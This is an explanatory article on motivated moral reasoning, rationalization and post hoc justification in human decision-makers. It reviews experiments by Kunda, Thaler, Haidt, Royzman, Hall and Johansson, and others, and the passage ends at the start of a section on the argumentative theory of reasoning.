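# Motivated moral reasoning and post hoc justification in human decision-makers

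## What motivated moral reasoning is and how it is studied

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by a wish to reach a particular conclusion. It is called motivated moral reasoning when the conclusion concerns what is right or permitted, such as whether one may keep money, break a promise or stay in office. A related concept is post hoc justification, giving reasons for a judgment or act that those reasons did not cause. Some psychologists think most everyday moral judgment works this way: people first have a moral intuition, a quick sense that something is right or wrong, and then come up with reasons for it.

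In a hypothetical case, a minister's government is trailing in the polls three weeks before an election, and she would like to postpone it. A river then floods two provinces. She announces a six-month delay, saying that displaced citizens could not vote.

### Good reasons, lies and self-deception

Whether the flood is a good reason to delay the election depends on how many polling stations are under water, whether displaced people can vote elsewhere, whether the law allows a delay, and why the delay should last six months rather than six weeks. Her motives have no bearing on any of this. The same facts would be just as strong a reason if a rival who was ahead in the polls cited them.

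Suppose she had decided on the delay before the rain began, and her staff then looked for reasons to support it. The flood would be a post hoc justification even if it were an excellent reason for the delay. Rationalization is the kind of post hoc justification that presents a favored judgment as the outcome of good reasons. In *What is "Rationalization"?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that a person with a perfectly sound argument is still rationalizing if the wrong goals guided the reasoning. Schwitzgebel (2015) later proposed a definition in *A Theory of Rationalization*, in which a person rationalizes a claim when she believes it, tries to justify it so that the belief looks rational to herself or others, comes to accept the justification as her grounds, and holds the belief because of causes very different from those grounds.

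Rationalizing differs from lying in that the person believes the claim. If the minister knows that the vote could go ahead and tells the public that it could not, she is lying. She still knows the truth and could act on it if the delay became too harmful. If she has come to believe her own argument, she no longer knows anything that would lead her to correct it.

Confabulation means sincerely giving a false account of why one judged or acted as one did. Suppose a biographer asks the minister years later why she made her decision. She answers, in good faith, that the pictures of drowned villages persuaded her, though she had made up her mind before anyone took them. She is mistaken about her own past reasons, and the mistake need not be motivated by any wish.

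The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-deception (2023) describes it, in general terms, as acquiring and keeping a belief against strong contrary evidence because of desires or emotions that favor the belief. For example, a minister would be deceiving herself if her engineers reported that closed stations would reopen within ten days and, because she wanted to believe otherwise, she persuaded herself that engineers are always too optimistic. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, adds that a false belief caused by stupidity or missing information does not count, because the self-deceiver is at some level aware of what would lead her to the right belief. Philosophers disagree about whether she must deceive herself on purpose.

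All these ministers could give the same speech, so a listener cannot tell them apart by its wording. A minister who has deceived herself cannot tell by introspection which kind she is. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments, in which researchers can assign the motive and observe what changes.

### Kunda's account: a wish needs a reasonable case

Most later work starts from the psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), which distinguishes two kinds of goal. A person with an accuracy goal wants the true conclusion, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants one particular conclusion. Both goals work by influencing which beliefs and rules of inference people use. People with accuracy goals favor those that seem most appropriate, and people with directional goals favor those that seem most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

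Accuracy goals often reduce bias. People who expect to defend their judgments to others think in more complex ways and rely less on first impressions. But in experiments by Philip Tetlock that Kunda reviewed, this expectation reduced bias only if people had it before they saw the information.

Kunda's theory centers on a limit to directional goals. People try to build a case for the conclusion they want that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach that conclusion only if they succeed. In Kunda's words, people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits." They search memory for supporting facts and combine them into new arguments. They feel objective throughout because they do not notice that they would have found different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion.

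A trivia experiment by Kunda and William Klein shows that people's wishes can bias their judgments, but that evidence limits the bias. Participants watched a man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Some expected him to be their partner in a game, and others expected to play against him. The future opponents rated his ability lower than the future partners did. They also thought luck played a larger part in the game and that the average student was better at it, which supported their lower rating. But even they judged him above average.

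The bias can disappear when people have little information to interpret. In a 1976 study, people who expected to date one of three strangers watched a taped discussion among the three and liked their future date best. In a later study, white men who expected to date a white woman learned only a few of her preferences, on matters such as food and color. They paid more attention to this information than men who expected a brief meeting, but they liked her no better. Kunda interprets this to mean that the information gave them no basis for a favorable impression. This comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

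Sports fans supply a similar case. Thomas Gilovich reminded fans of a fluke event that might have decided a game. Fans of the losing team recovered their faith in the team and thought it likelier to win a rematch. Without a fluke to point to, they lost some of that faith. The wish was presumably the same in both conditions, and the difference lay in whether an excuse was at hand. (Kunda grants that the two sets of fans may also have held different beliefs about their teams from the start.)

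If this account is right, whether people reach the conclusion they want depends as much on the arguments available to them as on how strongly they want it. A minister who wants to postpone an election may have to accept the date if there is no flood to cite, or if no one can turn the flood into a constitutional argument. A capable staff would make the delay easier to justify. Trying harder to be accurate would not necessarily make her less biased. Kunda suspected that accuracy goals might sometimes increase bias when a person also has a directional goal, meaning a wish to reach a particular conclusion, because someone who fears being wrong may put more effort into justifying it. No one had seriously tested this when Kunda wrote.

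Other people can also supply arguments for a belief, and they respond to what the audience wants. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Michael Thaler (2021) tested this with messages about politically charged facts, such as whether unemployment rose under Trump. Senders learned the correct answer and the receiver's party, then chose whether to send a true or a false message. Paying senders according to how truthful their receivers rated them made false messages 7.3 percentage points more common, an increase of 34 percent. The increase came from cases in which the truth went against the receiver's party. Senders without this incentive did not tailor their messages to party. Receivers rated both groups as equally truthful, so they did not discount for the tailoring. Strangers exchanging single messages online are in a very different position from cabinet advisers, but advisers also have an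 incentive to seem trustworthy to the people they inform.

Kunda located the bias mainly in memory, arguing that people recall the facts that suit them, but this part of her theory has weaker support than the rest. In *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a 2025 review of the field, Fabian Hutmacher, Regina Reichardt and Marlene Altenmüller report that people do remember congenial information better on average, but that the effect is small and varies a good deal between studies. They find the clearest evidence of bias at a later stage, when people judge information already in front of them.

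### Telling a wish from a belief or a mistake

Suppose the minister does overrate the flood as a reason for delay. She may do so because she wants to stay in office. But she may also have believed for years, on decent evidence, that floods seriously disrupt elections, in which case she would have said the same even with a comfortable lead. Or she may have misread a map. Her biased conclusion would be the same in all three cases, so we can't identify its cause from the conclusion alone.

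In the 1970s, critics argued that prior beliefs could explain every apparent case of wishful reasoning. People credit themselves with their successes, for example, but perhaps only because they expected to succeed. Kunda responded with a study in which people read an article claiming that caffeine endangers women's health. Women who drank a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who drank little. This difference did not appear among men, who presumably held the same prior beliefs about coffee, or among women when the article described the risk as mild. Heavy caffeine drinkers were therefore more skeptical only when the article described a serious risk to them. The study is a good one, but Kunda could not randomly assign people to be women or coffee drinkers, and her argument assumes that men and women began with the same beliefs.

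Separating the influence of people's desires from that of their prior beliefs is especially hard in politics, because partisans usually want what they already believe to be true. The usual experiments do not solve this problem. In one common design, researchers describe the same study to everyone but change its result to favor one party or the other. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, point out that this changes how surprising the result is as well as how welcome it is. A surprising result gives a reader some reason to suspect the method. As *Reasoning about climate change* (2023) explains, when evidence contradicts much of what a person knows, it can be rational to conclude that the source is unreliable.

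Three newer designs get around the problem in different ways. The cleanest comes from Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, and a little arithmetic shows why it works. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, becomes a sum if one writes probabilities as log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false). Thaler adds one term for the wish:

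*new log-odds = old log-odds + weight of the evidence + φ × pull of the wish*

φ (phi) measures how susceptible a person is to wishful thinking, and it is zero for a strict Bayesian. In most experiments, nobody knows how much weight the evidence deserves, so nobody can tell how much of a change in belief is due to wishful thinking.

To test for motivated reasoning, Thaler asked about 1,000 Americans factual questions with numerical answers, on topics such as crime, guns and climate. Each person gave a figure that they thought the true answer was equally likely to be above or below. A message then told them that the answer was higher, or lower, than their figure. It came either from a source that is always right or from one that is always wrong, and they had to guess which. Because they considered "higher" and "lower" equally likely, the message gave no clue to the source, and a Bayesian would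 not change their view of which source had sent it. Participants nonetheless rated messages that suited their party 9 percentage points more likely to come from the truthful source than messages that went against it. The bias was clear on eight of the nine political topics. Careless errors are unlikely to explain it, since they should not consistently favor a person's own party. Ratings of messages on neutral topics lay in between.

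This precision requires an unusual kind of news, since real arguments are not statements about the middle of one's own expectations. Andrew Little and Salvatore Nunnari instead used real ballot measures and published arguments about them, and varied the order in which people saw this material. Order should not affect a Bayesian's final belief, because the sum above is the same whichever piece of evidence is added first. Order can matter when people want a particular conclusion, because that wish can affect only how they treat what they read after forming it.

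Little and Nunnari (2025) report two experiments in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* The first, with 1,500 partisans, varied whether people learned of their party's endorsement before or after reading an argument. The endorsement swayed them heavily, but no more when it came first. In the second, people had to argue for or against a measure, on a randomly assigned side. When people learned their side only after reading the information, the two sides differed by about 7 percent in their willingness to vote for the measure. When they knew their side from the start, the gap was nearly 12 percent. So having to argue a side distorted how people read the information, while party loyalty alone did not. The minister also has a side to argue, and Little and Nunnari speculate that politicians and activists may be more prone to this distortion than ordinary voters.

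That null result for party loyalty fits poorly with Thaler's finding and with the results of a third approach, which uses blinding. In *Of preferences and priors*, Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked some people to judge the quality of a politically relevant study before they knew its result, and used those ratings as a benchmark for people who did know it. Over four experiments with 4,010 participants, people's preferences and prior beliefs each independently biased their judgments. The disagreement may be due to the tasks, since weighing a ballot measure differs from rating a study or guessing whether a source lies. Either way, it is a reason to doubt any single estimate of how much people's wishes distort their reasoning.

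Better experiments will not settle every question, because researchers also disagree about what an unbiased reasoner would do, as Hutmacher and colleagues note. Some think it is sensible to check unwelcome claims more carefully if one's existing views rest on good evidence. Others reply that people often chose the sources of those views because they liked them, so the views already reflect what they wanted to believe. The minister's long-standing opinion about floods and elections might have formed this way.

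### Effect sizes and replications

Other laboratories have failed to reproduce several famous findings about moral behavior and self-serving reasoning, so readers need a few statistical terms to judge the rest. Researchers often express the size of an effect as *d*, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals within a group vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a *d* of 0.5, about 69 percent of the treated group score above the untreated group's average, compared with 50 percent if the treatment had no effect. With a *d* of 0.2, about 58 percent do.

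An experimenter needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect (*d* = 0.2), but many older studies had a few dozen. With so few people, the results that reach the usual threshold for publication are mostly overestimates due to chance. Researchers could also engage in motivated reasoning themselves, trying several measures or ways of excluding participants and reporting the one that gave a publishable result, often without intending to cheat.

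In a preregistered replication, researchers repeat a study after publicly committing to its method and analysis before collecting data, so they cannot adjust either to suit the results. They usually recruit many more people than the original study did. Thaler ran one on his own design a year later with a new sample, and the result held.

A meta-analysis pools many studies of the same question into one average, normally giving larger studies more weight. If journals published the studies that found an effect and not those that didn't, the average will be too high, and a meta-analysis can then show a substantial effect where a large preregistered replication finds almost none. When the two conflict, the replication usually deserves more trust, provided that it reproduced the original conditions faithfully, which the original researchers often dispute. Hutmacher and colleagues judge the evidence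 that people rate welcome information more favorably than unwelcome information to be solid across many topics and methods, though they still want more systematic replication of the core findings.

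## Judgment first, reasons afterwards: the social intuitionist model

Kunda's theory explains how someone who wants a particular conclusion reaches it. But people also pass moral judgment on strangers when they have nothing to gain from the verdict. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that here too the judgment usually comes first and the reasons afterwards. He called this theory the social intuitionist model in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). The dog in the title is moral judgment, and the tail is moral reasoning, which people wrongly believe drives their judgments.

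Haidt was arguing against a tradition led by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. Kohlberg interviewed people about dilemmas, such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that may save his dying wife, and ranked their answers on six levels of sophistication. He assumed that people reason their way to a verdict, with feelings as one of the inputs. Haidt objected that such interviews cannot show this, because someone who explains a verdict well may have reached it another way.

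Haidt defines moral reasoning as a conscious activity with several steps, in which a person works from information about people to a judgment of them. A moral intuition comes with a feeling of approval or dislike, and the person notices no steps leading to it. Haidt counts both as forms of thinking, so his theory does not treat emotion and thought as opposites. He claims only to describe how people usually judge, not to recommend trusting intuitions, which he grants can lead to disastrous public policy.

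### The six links

Suppose Anna hears that her neighbor Tom has moved his mother into a care home and sold her house. She disapproves at once, which Haidt calls the intuitive judgment link. When her husband asks what is so bad about it, she looks for arguments to support her verdict, such as that Tom did it for the money and that his mother was managing well enough. This is the post hoc reasoning link. She then gives her husband these arguments, which may persuade him (the reasoned persuasion link). Haidt thinks an argument works by making the listener see the case in a new way and so giving him a new intuition, as Martin Luther King's images and metaphors did in the "I Have a Dream" speech, rather than by logic. Her husband may also come to agree without hearing any argument, through the social persuasion link, because people tend to share the judgments of those they like.

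The other two links need only one person. Anna might work out by sheer logic that Tom did nothing wrong, even though her first feeling was that he had. Haidt calls this the reasoned judgment link and expects it mainly when the intuition is weak and the person has enough mental capacity. Even then, he suspects, the original feeling often persists beneath the new opinion. Or Anna might imagine being Tom, getting up four times a night to help his mother, and have a new feeling that conflicts with her first. In this case, which Haidt calls the private reflection link, she either follows the stronger feeling or applies a principle to choose between them.

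Haidt believes that the first four links account for most moral judgments. In his account, a person's reasoning does change moral judgments, but mostly other people's. He thinks people rarely overturn their own intuitions by private reasoning, though philosophers may be an exception. When Anna argues with her husband, her reasons prompt an intuition in him, and he replies with reasons of his own that can affect her in the same way. Friends who begin without strong feelings tend to converge. If both begin with strong and opposite intuitions, each rebuttal only prompts the other person to look for more support for their existing view.

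In the model, judgment comes before reasoning, whether or not self-interest is involved. Anna's reasons are post hoc even though she gains nothing by condemning Tom. The minister who postpones an election after a flood may sincerely feel that delay is the decent thing to do, and her wish to stay in office may have produced that feeling. Haidt's and Kunda's accounts both describe her search for reasons to support the feeling, but Kunda's also explains where the feeling came from.

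### Why Haidt doubts that reasoning causes judgment

Haidt gives four reasons to doubt that reasoning causes moral judgment. One is that people evaluate things very quickly. They react to a word or a face as good or bad within about a quarter of a second, and the impressions they form from five seconds of someone's behavior closely match those they form at leisure. So people could judge someone before they begin to reason. But these experiments measured reactions to words, faces and personalities, and it takes longer to grasp that someone broke a promise, and why.

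People also reason from motives other than finding the truth. They want to get on with others, and those who expected to discuss an issue with a partner whose views they knew moved toward those views before the discussion. They also want to protect the beliefs that define them. Haidt compares the moral reasoner to a lawyer building a case, whereas Kohlberg's tradition pictured a judge. He allows that reasoning may be objective when people have time, want to be accurate, and have no earlier verdict or relationship to protect. Those conditions sometimes hold in a psychologist's interview about the Heinz dilemma, which may be why such interviews made moral reasoning look so impartial.

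The evidence that bears most directly on post hoc justification concerns how people explain themselves. In a 1966 experiment, Richard Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people electric shocks. Some had first taken a placebo pill that, according to the experimenters, caused the same symptoms as a shock, such as a pounding heart. These people put up with four times as much shock, apparently because they blamed the pill for what they felt. But only a quarter of them said they had made this connection. The others came up with different explanations, and one suggested that building radios as a boy had accustomed him to shocks. Nisbett and Timothy Wilson concluded that people cannot observe what caused their behavior, so they pick a plausible theory from the stock that their culture supplies. (Any one participant might still have been right about himself, since the experiment identifies the cause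 only for the group.)

Confabulation is more dramatic in split-brain patients, who have had the main connection between the two halves of the brain surgically cut. The right half can direct the left hand to do something for reasons that never reach the left half, which controls speech. When asked about the action, the patients fluently explain it anyway. Haidt thinks ordinary moral explanation is similar. Young children often say that an act is wrong because the person will get into trouble, but this cannot be the rule they judge by, because they also say that hitting is wrong when nobody punishes it.

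Haidt's remaining argument is about conduct rather than judgment. Psychopaths know the moral rules and understand the consequences of their actions, but do not care. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the bridge of the nose, can solve hypothetical moral dilemmas normally but still make terrible decisions in life, because they no longer respond emotionally to their choices. Scores on tests of moral reasoning predict behavior only weakly and inconsistently once researchers allow for intelligence. This is good evidence that moral conduct depends on feeling. It is weaker evidence about how healthy people reach verdicts, because someone could reason her way to a verdict and still need feeling to act on it.

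### Moral dumbfounding

Haidt acknowledged that much of this evidence came from outside morality, and he presented the model as a plausible alternative rather than an established fact. His most direct evidence was a study from the year before, with Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy. They interviewed about 30 University of Virginia undergraduates on five situations. In one story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once while on vacation. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. In another, a woman who works in a pathology lab cooks and eats a piece of a human body donated for research. The researchers wrote both stories so that nobody was harmed. For comparison, they used the Heinz dilemma, in which two people's interests conflict, and two offers that were off-putting but not immoral: to drink juice after a sterilized cockroach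 had been in it, and to sign away one's soul for two dollars.

After each answer the experimenter played devil's advocate. If a student condemned Julie and Mark because of the risk of birth defects, the experimenter pointed to the contraception. The share of students who said that what the siblings did was OK rose from 20 percent at first to 32 percent by the end. The rest held to their verdict, and many admitted that they could not explain it or fell back on declarations such as "it's just wrong." They made these declarations significantly more often about incest than about Heinz. Haidt and his colleagues called this moral dumbfounding, "the stubborn and puzzled maintenance of a judgment without supporting reasons."

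In the interview *Jonathan Haidt* (2005), with the philosopher Tamler Sommers, Haidt said that nobody decided the act was fine after being reminded about contraception. Students kept offering new reasons, and when they ran out, some laughed in embarrassment, while others were comfortable having no reason. When Sommers later pressed him to say what made one of his own moral beliefs true, Haidt replied, "Now I feel like I'm the subject of one of my own dumbfounding experiments."

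The study was very influential for its size. McHugh (2018), in *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, notes that it was the only direct evidence for dumbfounding and never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Neither did a follow-up that Haidt and Björklund described in 2008, as quoted in the university lecture notes *Moral Dumbfounding*. In the follow-up, half of the participants had to do an attention task during the interview. This made them more likely to be dumbfounded, but it did not change their verdicts or make them easier to persuade. The result fits Haidt's model well, because if people were reasoning their way to a verdict, a burden on their reasoning should have changed some of the verdicts.

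### Whether the participants had reasons after all

The experimenter in the 2000 study treated a reason as defeated once the story contradicted it, but a student may not have believed the story. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 students to rate how believable the story's details were on a scale from 0 to 100. The students gave an average rating of 83 to the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only about 25 to the claim that sex would not damage the relationship, and 20 to the claim that it would have no bad consequences for anyone close to them.

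Royzman and colleagues then repeated the interview with 28 other students, who could choose their reasons from a printed list. Of these, 21 condemned the act. When the experimenter insisted that "no harm has occurred or will occur," none of those who heard the argument changed their verdict, but they withdrew most of their reasons. The average number fell from about two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 at some point chose the option stating that they had no strong reason but felt it was wrong. They seemed as dumbfounded as Haidt's students. But all 21 said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences. The experimenters asked 17 of them about the contradiction, and all 17 conceded that they should not have given up their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm would follow.

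Students also dropped reasons that the experimenter had not refuted. Some had objected that the siblings *could* have been hurt. An assurance that no harm occurred does not answer that objection, because taking a risk can be wrong even if nobody is hurt, as when a drunk driver gets home safely.

In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to condemn the act, meaning they believed both that nobody was harmed and that breaking a moral norm is acceptable when nobody is harmed. Fourteen students qualified, and ten of them saw nothing wrong with what Julie and Mark did. The researchers interviewed the other four and pointed out the inconsistency. One changed her verdict, one changed her principle, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. That left one student out of 53 who was dumbfounded in the strict sense.

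In *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020), Cillian McHugh and three colleagues defend the phenomenon. They accept that some of the original participants had reasons, but object to how Royzman's team credited people with them. They argue that agreeing with a reason supplied by a questionnaire does not mean that one judged for that reason, since a person who rationalizes would also agree. They also point out that the count fell from four to one only after interviewers had confronted the students with their inconsistencies, which is a form of social pressure.

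McHugh and colleagues therefore set a stricter standard. They credited participants with a reason for their verdict only if the participants both mentioned it unprompted, in their own words, and later endorsed it. In a second study, participants also had to apply the harm principle consistently to other situations, which few did. Dumbfounding reappeared under these criteria. The standard is perhaps too strict, because a person may have a reason and fail to write it down.

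The size of the effect therefore depends largely on who counts as having a reason. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) had earlier given several scenarios to college students and people online, and measured how many admitted they had no reason.

| Study | Who counts as dumbfounded | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Haidt, Björklund and Murphy (2000) | Anyone who did not call the siblings' act OK after the challenge | 68% |
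| McHugh and colleagues (2017) | People who kept their verdict and admitted having no reason | 20% of students, 16% online |
| The same study, wider measure | The same, plus people who only declared the act wrong | 32% of students, 24% online |
| Royzman and colleagues (2015), before interviews | People who condemned the act with no belief in harm and no rule against harmless violations | 4 of 53 (8%) |
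| Royzman and colleagues (2015), after interviews | Those who still did so after seeing the inconsistency | 1 of 53 (2%) |

Two later studies add to the case that some moral dumbfounding is real. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found dumbfounded responses outside the West, in samples from China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2023), a preregistered study, found that people gave fewer reasons when their attention was occupied, which supports part of the unpublished result from 2008.

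The deeper disagreement is over where the belief in harm comes from. Students may condemn the siblings because they expect harm, or they may expect harm because they already condemn the siblings. Royzman and colleagues concede that people tend to infer harm from wrongness. Correlations cannot settle which comes first. In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) asked 205 people to rate a milder version of the story, about first cousins. Ratings of wrongness correlated at 0.61 with the perceived risk of harm and at 0.80 with disgust. Their last experiment is more informative because it changed what people were thinking about. When the researchers drew attention to harms that could have happened but did not, people judged the acts more harshly. So at least one reason, the potential for harm, has some causal influence on these judgments,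 even for the taboo acts that Haidt chose to show the opposite.

### Verdicts people cannot account for

People can judge by a consistent principle without being able to state it, much as speakers follow grammar rules they could not write down. Marc Hauser, Fiery Cushman and colleagues found a moral example in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), an online study of about 5,000 people. In one scenario, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Nearly nine in ten people thought it permissible to divert the trolley, but only about one in ten thought it permissible to push the man.

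The pattern fits the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect. But most participants could not justify the difference between their own two verdicts. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, describe this kind of failure as a central motive for the intuitionist challenge to Kohlberg. People can explain some of their moral distinctions, however. In an earlier study, Cushman, Young and Hauser found that most people could say that harmful actions seemed worse to them than harmful omissions, while far fewer could state the principle about harm as a means.

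Many Labs 2, a project in which teams around the world repeated 28 published findings, included the trolley comparison in 2018. About 71 percent of people allowed the diversion and 17 percent allowed the push, an effect of *d* = 1.35 (95 percent confidence interval 1.28 to 1.41), compared with 2.50 in the original study. FORRT's *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed because the effect shrank by about half, though it is still very large by the usual conventions. The effect size measures only the gap between the two verdicts. The 2007 paper's title claim, that people cannot explain the gap, rests on other evidence.

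This matters for Haidt's argument because, as McHugh and colleagues note, he does not clearly distinguish *reasoning* from *reasons* as causes of judgment. The trolley results suggest that many people's verdicts do not come from conscious reasoning, but those people may still be responding to a morally relevant difference that they cannot put into words.

### Defending a choice one never made

If people knew the reasons for their judgments, they should notice when asked to explain one they never made. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested this in 2005 with a card trick. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph, or on some trials secretly the other one, and asked for the reasons for the choice. Participants noticed the switch at the time on only about 13 percent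 of the switched trials, and on no more than 26 percent even counting suspicions they voiced afterwards.

Those who missed the switch explained their choice without difficulty. Some cited features that only the rejected woman had, such as her earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness. They found that these explanations were about as specific, emotional and certain as explanations of real choices. People may therefore build their explanations of real choices in the same way, and be right more often because the choice happened to be theirs.

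People may care little which face they picked. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg tried the same trick on moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a Swedish park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements, either general moral principles or current controversies. The form had a patch of paper that came off when participants turned the page, reversing the meaning of two statements. A person who had agreed that governments should not monitor citizens' messages would now appear to have agreed that they should. The experimenter then asked participants to read some answers aloud and explain them. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of the two reversals, and 53 percent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had marked minutes before.

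Some participants may have assumed they had misread the original statement and politely gone along with the altered one. Others may not have held a firm view to begin with. Even so, the experiment separates reasons from judgment more cleanly than the dumbfounding studies do, because critics of those studies can always suggest that the participant had an unspoken reason. Here people gave reasons for a position they had not taken, so those reasons can't have led to their original answer.

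### Reasoning that came earlier

Conscious reasoning may still have shaped these intuitions long before the experiment. The psychologists Pizarro and Bloom made this the central argument of *The intelligence of the moral intuitions* (2003), their reply to Haidt. A woman who gave up meat ten years ago after weeks of thought may now feel instant revulsion at a steak. An experimenter would record her quick, effortless verdict as an intuition, with reasons coming afterwards. Pizarro and Bloom added that people do deliberate about the moral problems in their own lives.

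Haidt answered in the same year that his model allowed for such cases, through its two private links, but that they are uncommon. The dispute is therefore about how often they occur, which depends on what counts as a moral judgment. In the interview with Sommers, Haidt counted any sense that another person has done something good or bad, and observed that a city driver may have many in a day. Deliberation is bound to be a tiny share of that total. It may be a much larger share of the decisions that people regard as important, such as whether to leave a marriage or report a colleague, but no one has a good estimate of that share.

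Fine (2006), in *Is the emotional dog wagging its rational tail, or chasing it?*, argues that conscious thought can also intervene between an intuition and the judgment. Most of her evidence concerns stereotypes, which Haidt had cited as an example of automatic moral judgment. In one experiment, students listened to a description of an elderly woman while switching off a light whenever it came on. Those who expected to work with her for a cash prize described her in less stereotypical terms. They were also slower to switch off the light, which indicates that they were spending mental effort on thinking about her. In another experiment, only people who wanted to be accurate and had attention to spare resisted the impressions created by earlier words. Fine adds that people who feel guilty about a prejudiced reaction can learn to stop it, at first through deliberate reasoning and later automatically.

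Several of these studies relied on priming, in which researchers expose people to words about, say, hostility and then have them judge an ambiguous character. In 2018 more than twenty laboratories repeated the 1979 experiment behind this method and found almost no effect. The result equally weakens one of Fine's examples and the research on automatic stereotyping that Haidt used to support his first link. The study of Hilda does not depend on priming, but it measured impressions of a person's character rather than judgments of conduct.

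Fine cites closer evidence from brain imaging. In 2004 Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people as they considered hard dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding and killing a group of townspeople. Regions associated with abstract reasoning were more active during these dilemmas than during easy ones, and more active still when people approved of smothering the baby. Fine thinks this activity is unlikely to reflect post hoc justification, because no one had asked the participants to justify their answers. People may justify themselves silently, but the extra activity when they approved is easier to explain if they were overriding a first reaction.

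### Do arguments change people's minds?

In *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012), Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Greene directly tested whether an argument could change people's judgment of Julie and Mark. Some participants read a weak defense of the siblings, that more lovemaking means more love in the world. Others read a stronger one, that humans evolved to feel disgust at incest because it produces unhealthy children, so the disgust is no guide to a case with reliable contraception. When people answered immediately, which argument they had read made no difference. When they had to wait two minutes, those who had read the strong argument found the siblings' behavior more acceptable than those who had read the weak one.

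Haidt could describe this as reasoned persuasion, since the argument came from someone else. But he supposed that arguments persuade by triggering new feelings rather than by their logic. It is hard to see why an argument about the evolution of disgust would take two minutes to trigger a feeling, or why a weak argument would fail to trigger one. A more natural reading is that people used the time to think about whether the argument was good.

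Reasons may only rarely change people's moral judgments. In *Reasons Probably Won't Change Your Mind* (Matthew Stanley and colleagues, 2018), participants chose between two options in a moral dilemma and then read reasons for their own choice, for the other option or for both. People who read only opposing reasons were somewhat more likely to switch than people who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small, and most people kept their first decision whatever they read. They also rated the reasons on their own side as better. People who said they had reasoned their way to the original decision did this just as much as people who had gone with their gut.

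These findings are compatible because Stanley's participants had committed to a verdict before they read the arguments, and Paxton's had not. Haidt similarly suggested that moral reasoning can influence people before a conflict begins, though seldom during one. Time and a sustained case also help. In 2020 Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported an experiment with 1,332 university students, some of whom studied the ethics of eating meat in a philosophy class while the others studied charitable giving. Afterwards 43 percent of the first group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 percent of the second. Campus dining records showed that the share of the first group's purchases that contained meat fell from 52 to 45 percent, while the second group's did not change. Few people will ever take such a class, but the arguments did change the students'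 judgments and, modestly, what they ate.

### What remains of the model

Haidt's most sweeping claim, that private reasoning rarely shapes moral judgment, now looks too strong. Nobody has shown that it rarely does so in decisions people take time over, and reasons demonstrably change some verdicts even on the stories he used. Two narrower claims have held up better. People are poor at identifying the causes of their own judgments, and once committed to a verdict, they produce and prefer reasons that support it. Haidt's account does not explain why people should be better at defending verdicts than at testing them, a question the argumentative theory of reasoning addresses.

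Reasons that played no part in a judgment can still influence later ones, so the image of reasons as a tail that merely follows the dog also needs correcting. In 2018, Strandberg, Johansson, Hall and colleagues returned to choice blindness with political opinions. They altered people's answers to a survey, as before, and participants corrected only about half of the alterations. Some participants only had to confirm the false answers, while others also had to argue for them. A week later both groups had shifted toward the planted opinion, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had argued for it. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same result. If the minister's staff write her a speech about displaced voters, her reasons may be post hoc at first, but after she has delivered it a few times they may be part of why she refuses to set a date.

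## Why people produce one-sided reasons: the argumentative theory of reasoning

Mercier and Sperber argue in *Why do humans reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly because it helped people persuade others and judge others' arguments. This argumentative theory of reasoning would explain why people are better at defending a verdict than at testing it. If the theory is right, someone who thinks only of reasons for her own side is using reasoning as it evolved to be used, though she may well end up with a false belief.

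Mercier and Sperber think reasoning performs too badly to have evolved to improve individuals' beliefs and decisions. Philosophers since Descartes have usually assumed that this is its purpose, and many psychologists add that it works by correcting hasty intuitions. But people fail simple logic problems, and when they reason about an intuitive answer, they mostly defend it. In biology, a trait's function is the effect that explains why it evolved and persisted, and we can often infer it from what the trait does best. Human feet allow both running and walking, but their flat posture suits walking better, which is strong evidence that walking is their main function. Mercier and Sperber look for similar evidence in what people reason well and badly about.

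Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" narrowly, to mean considering a reason for a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. Most inferences happen without any awareness of reasons, as when someone sees a friend's face and knows that she is upset.

### How arguments overcome distrust

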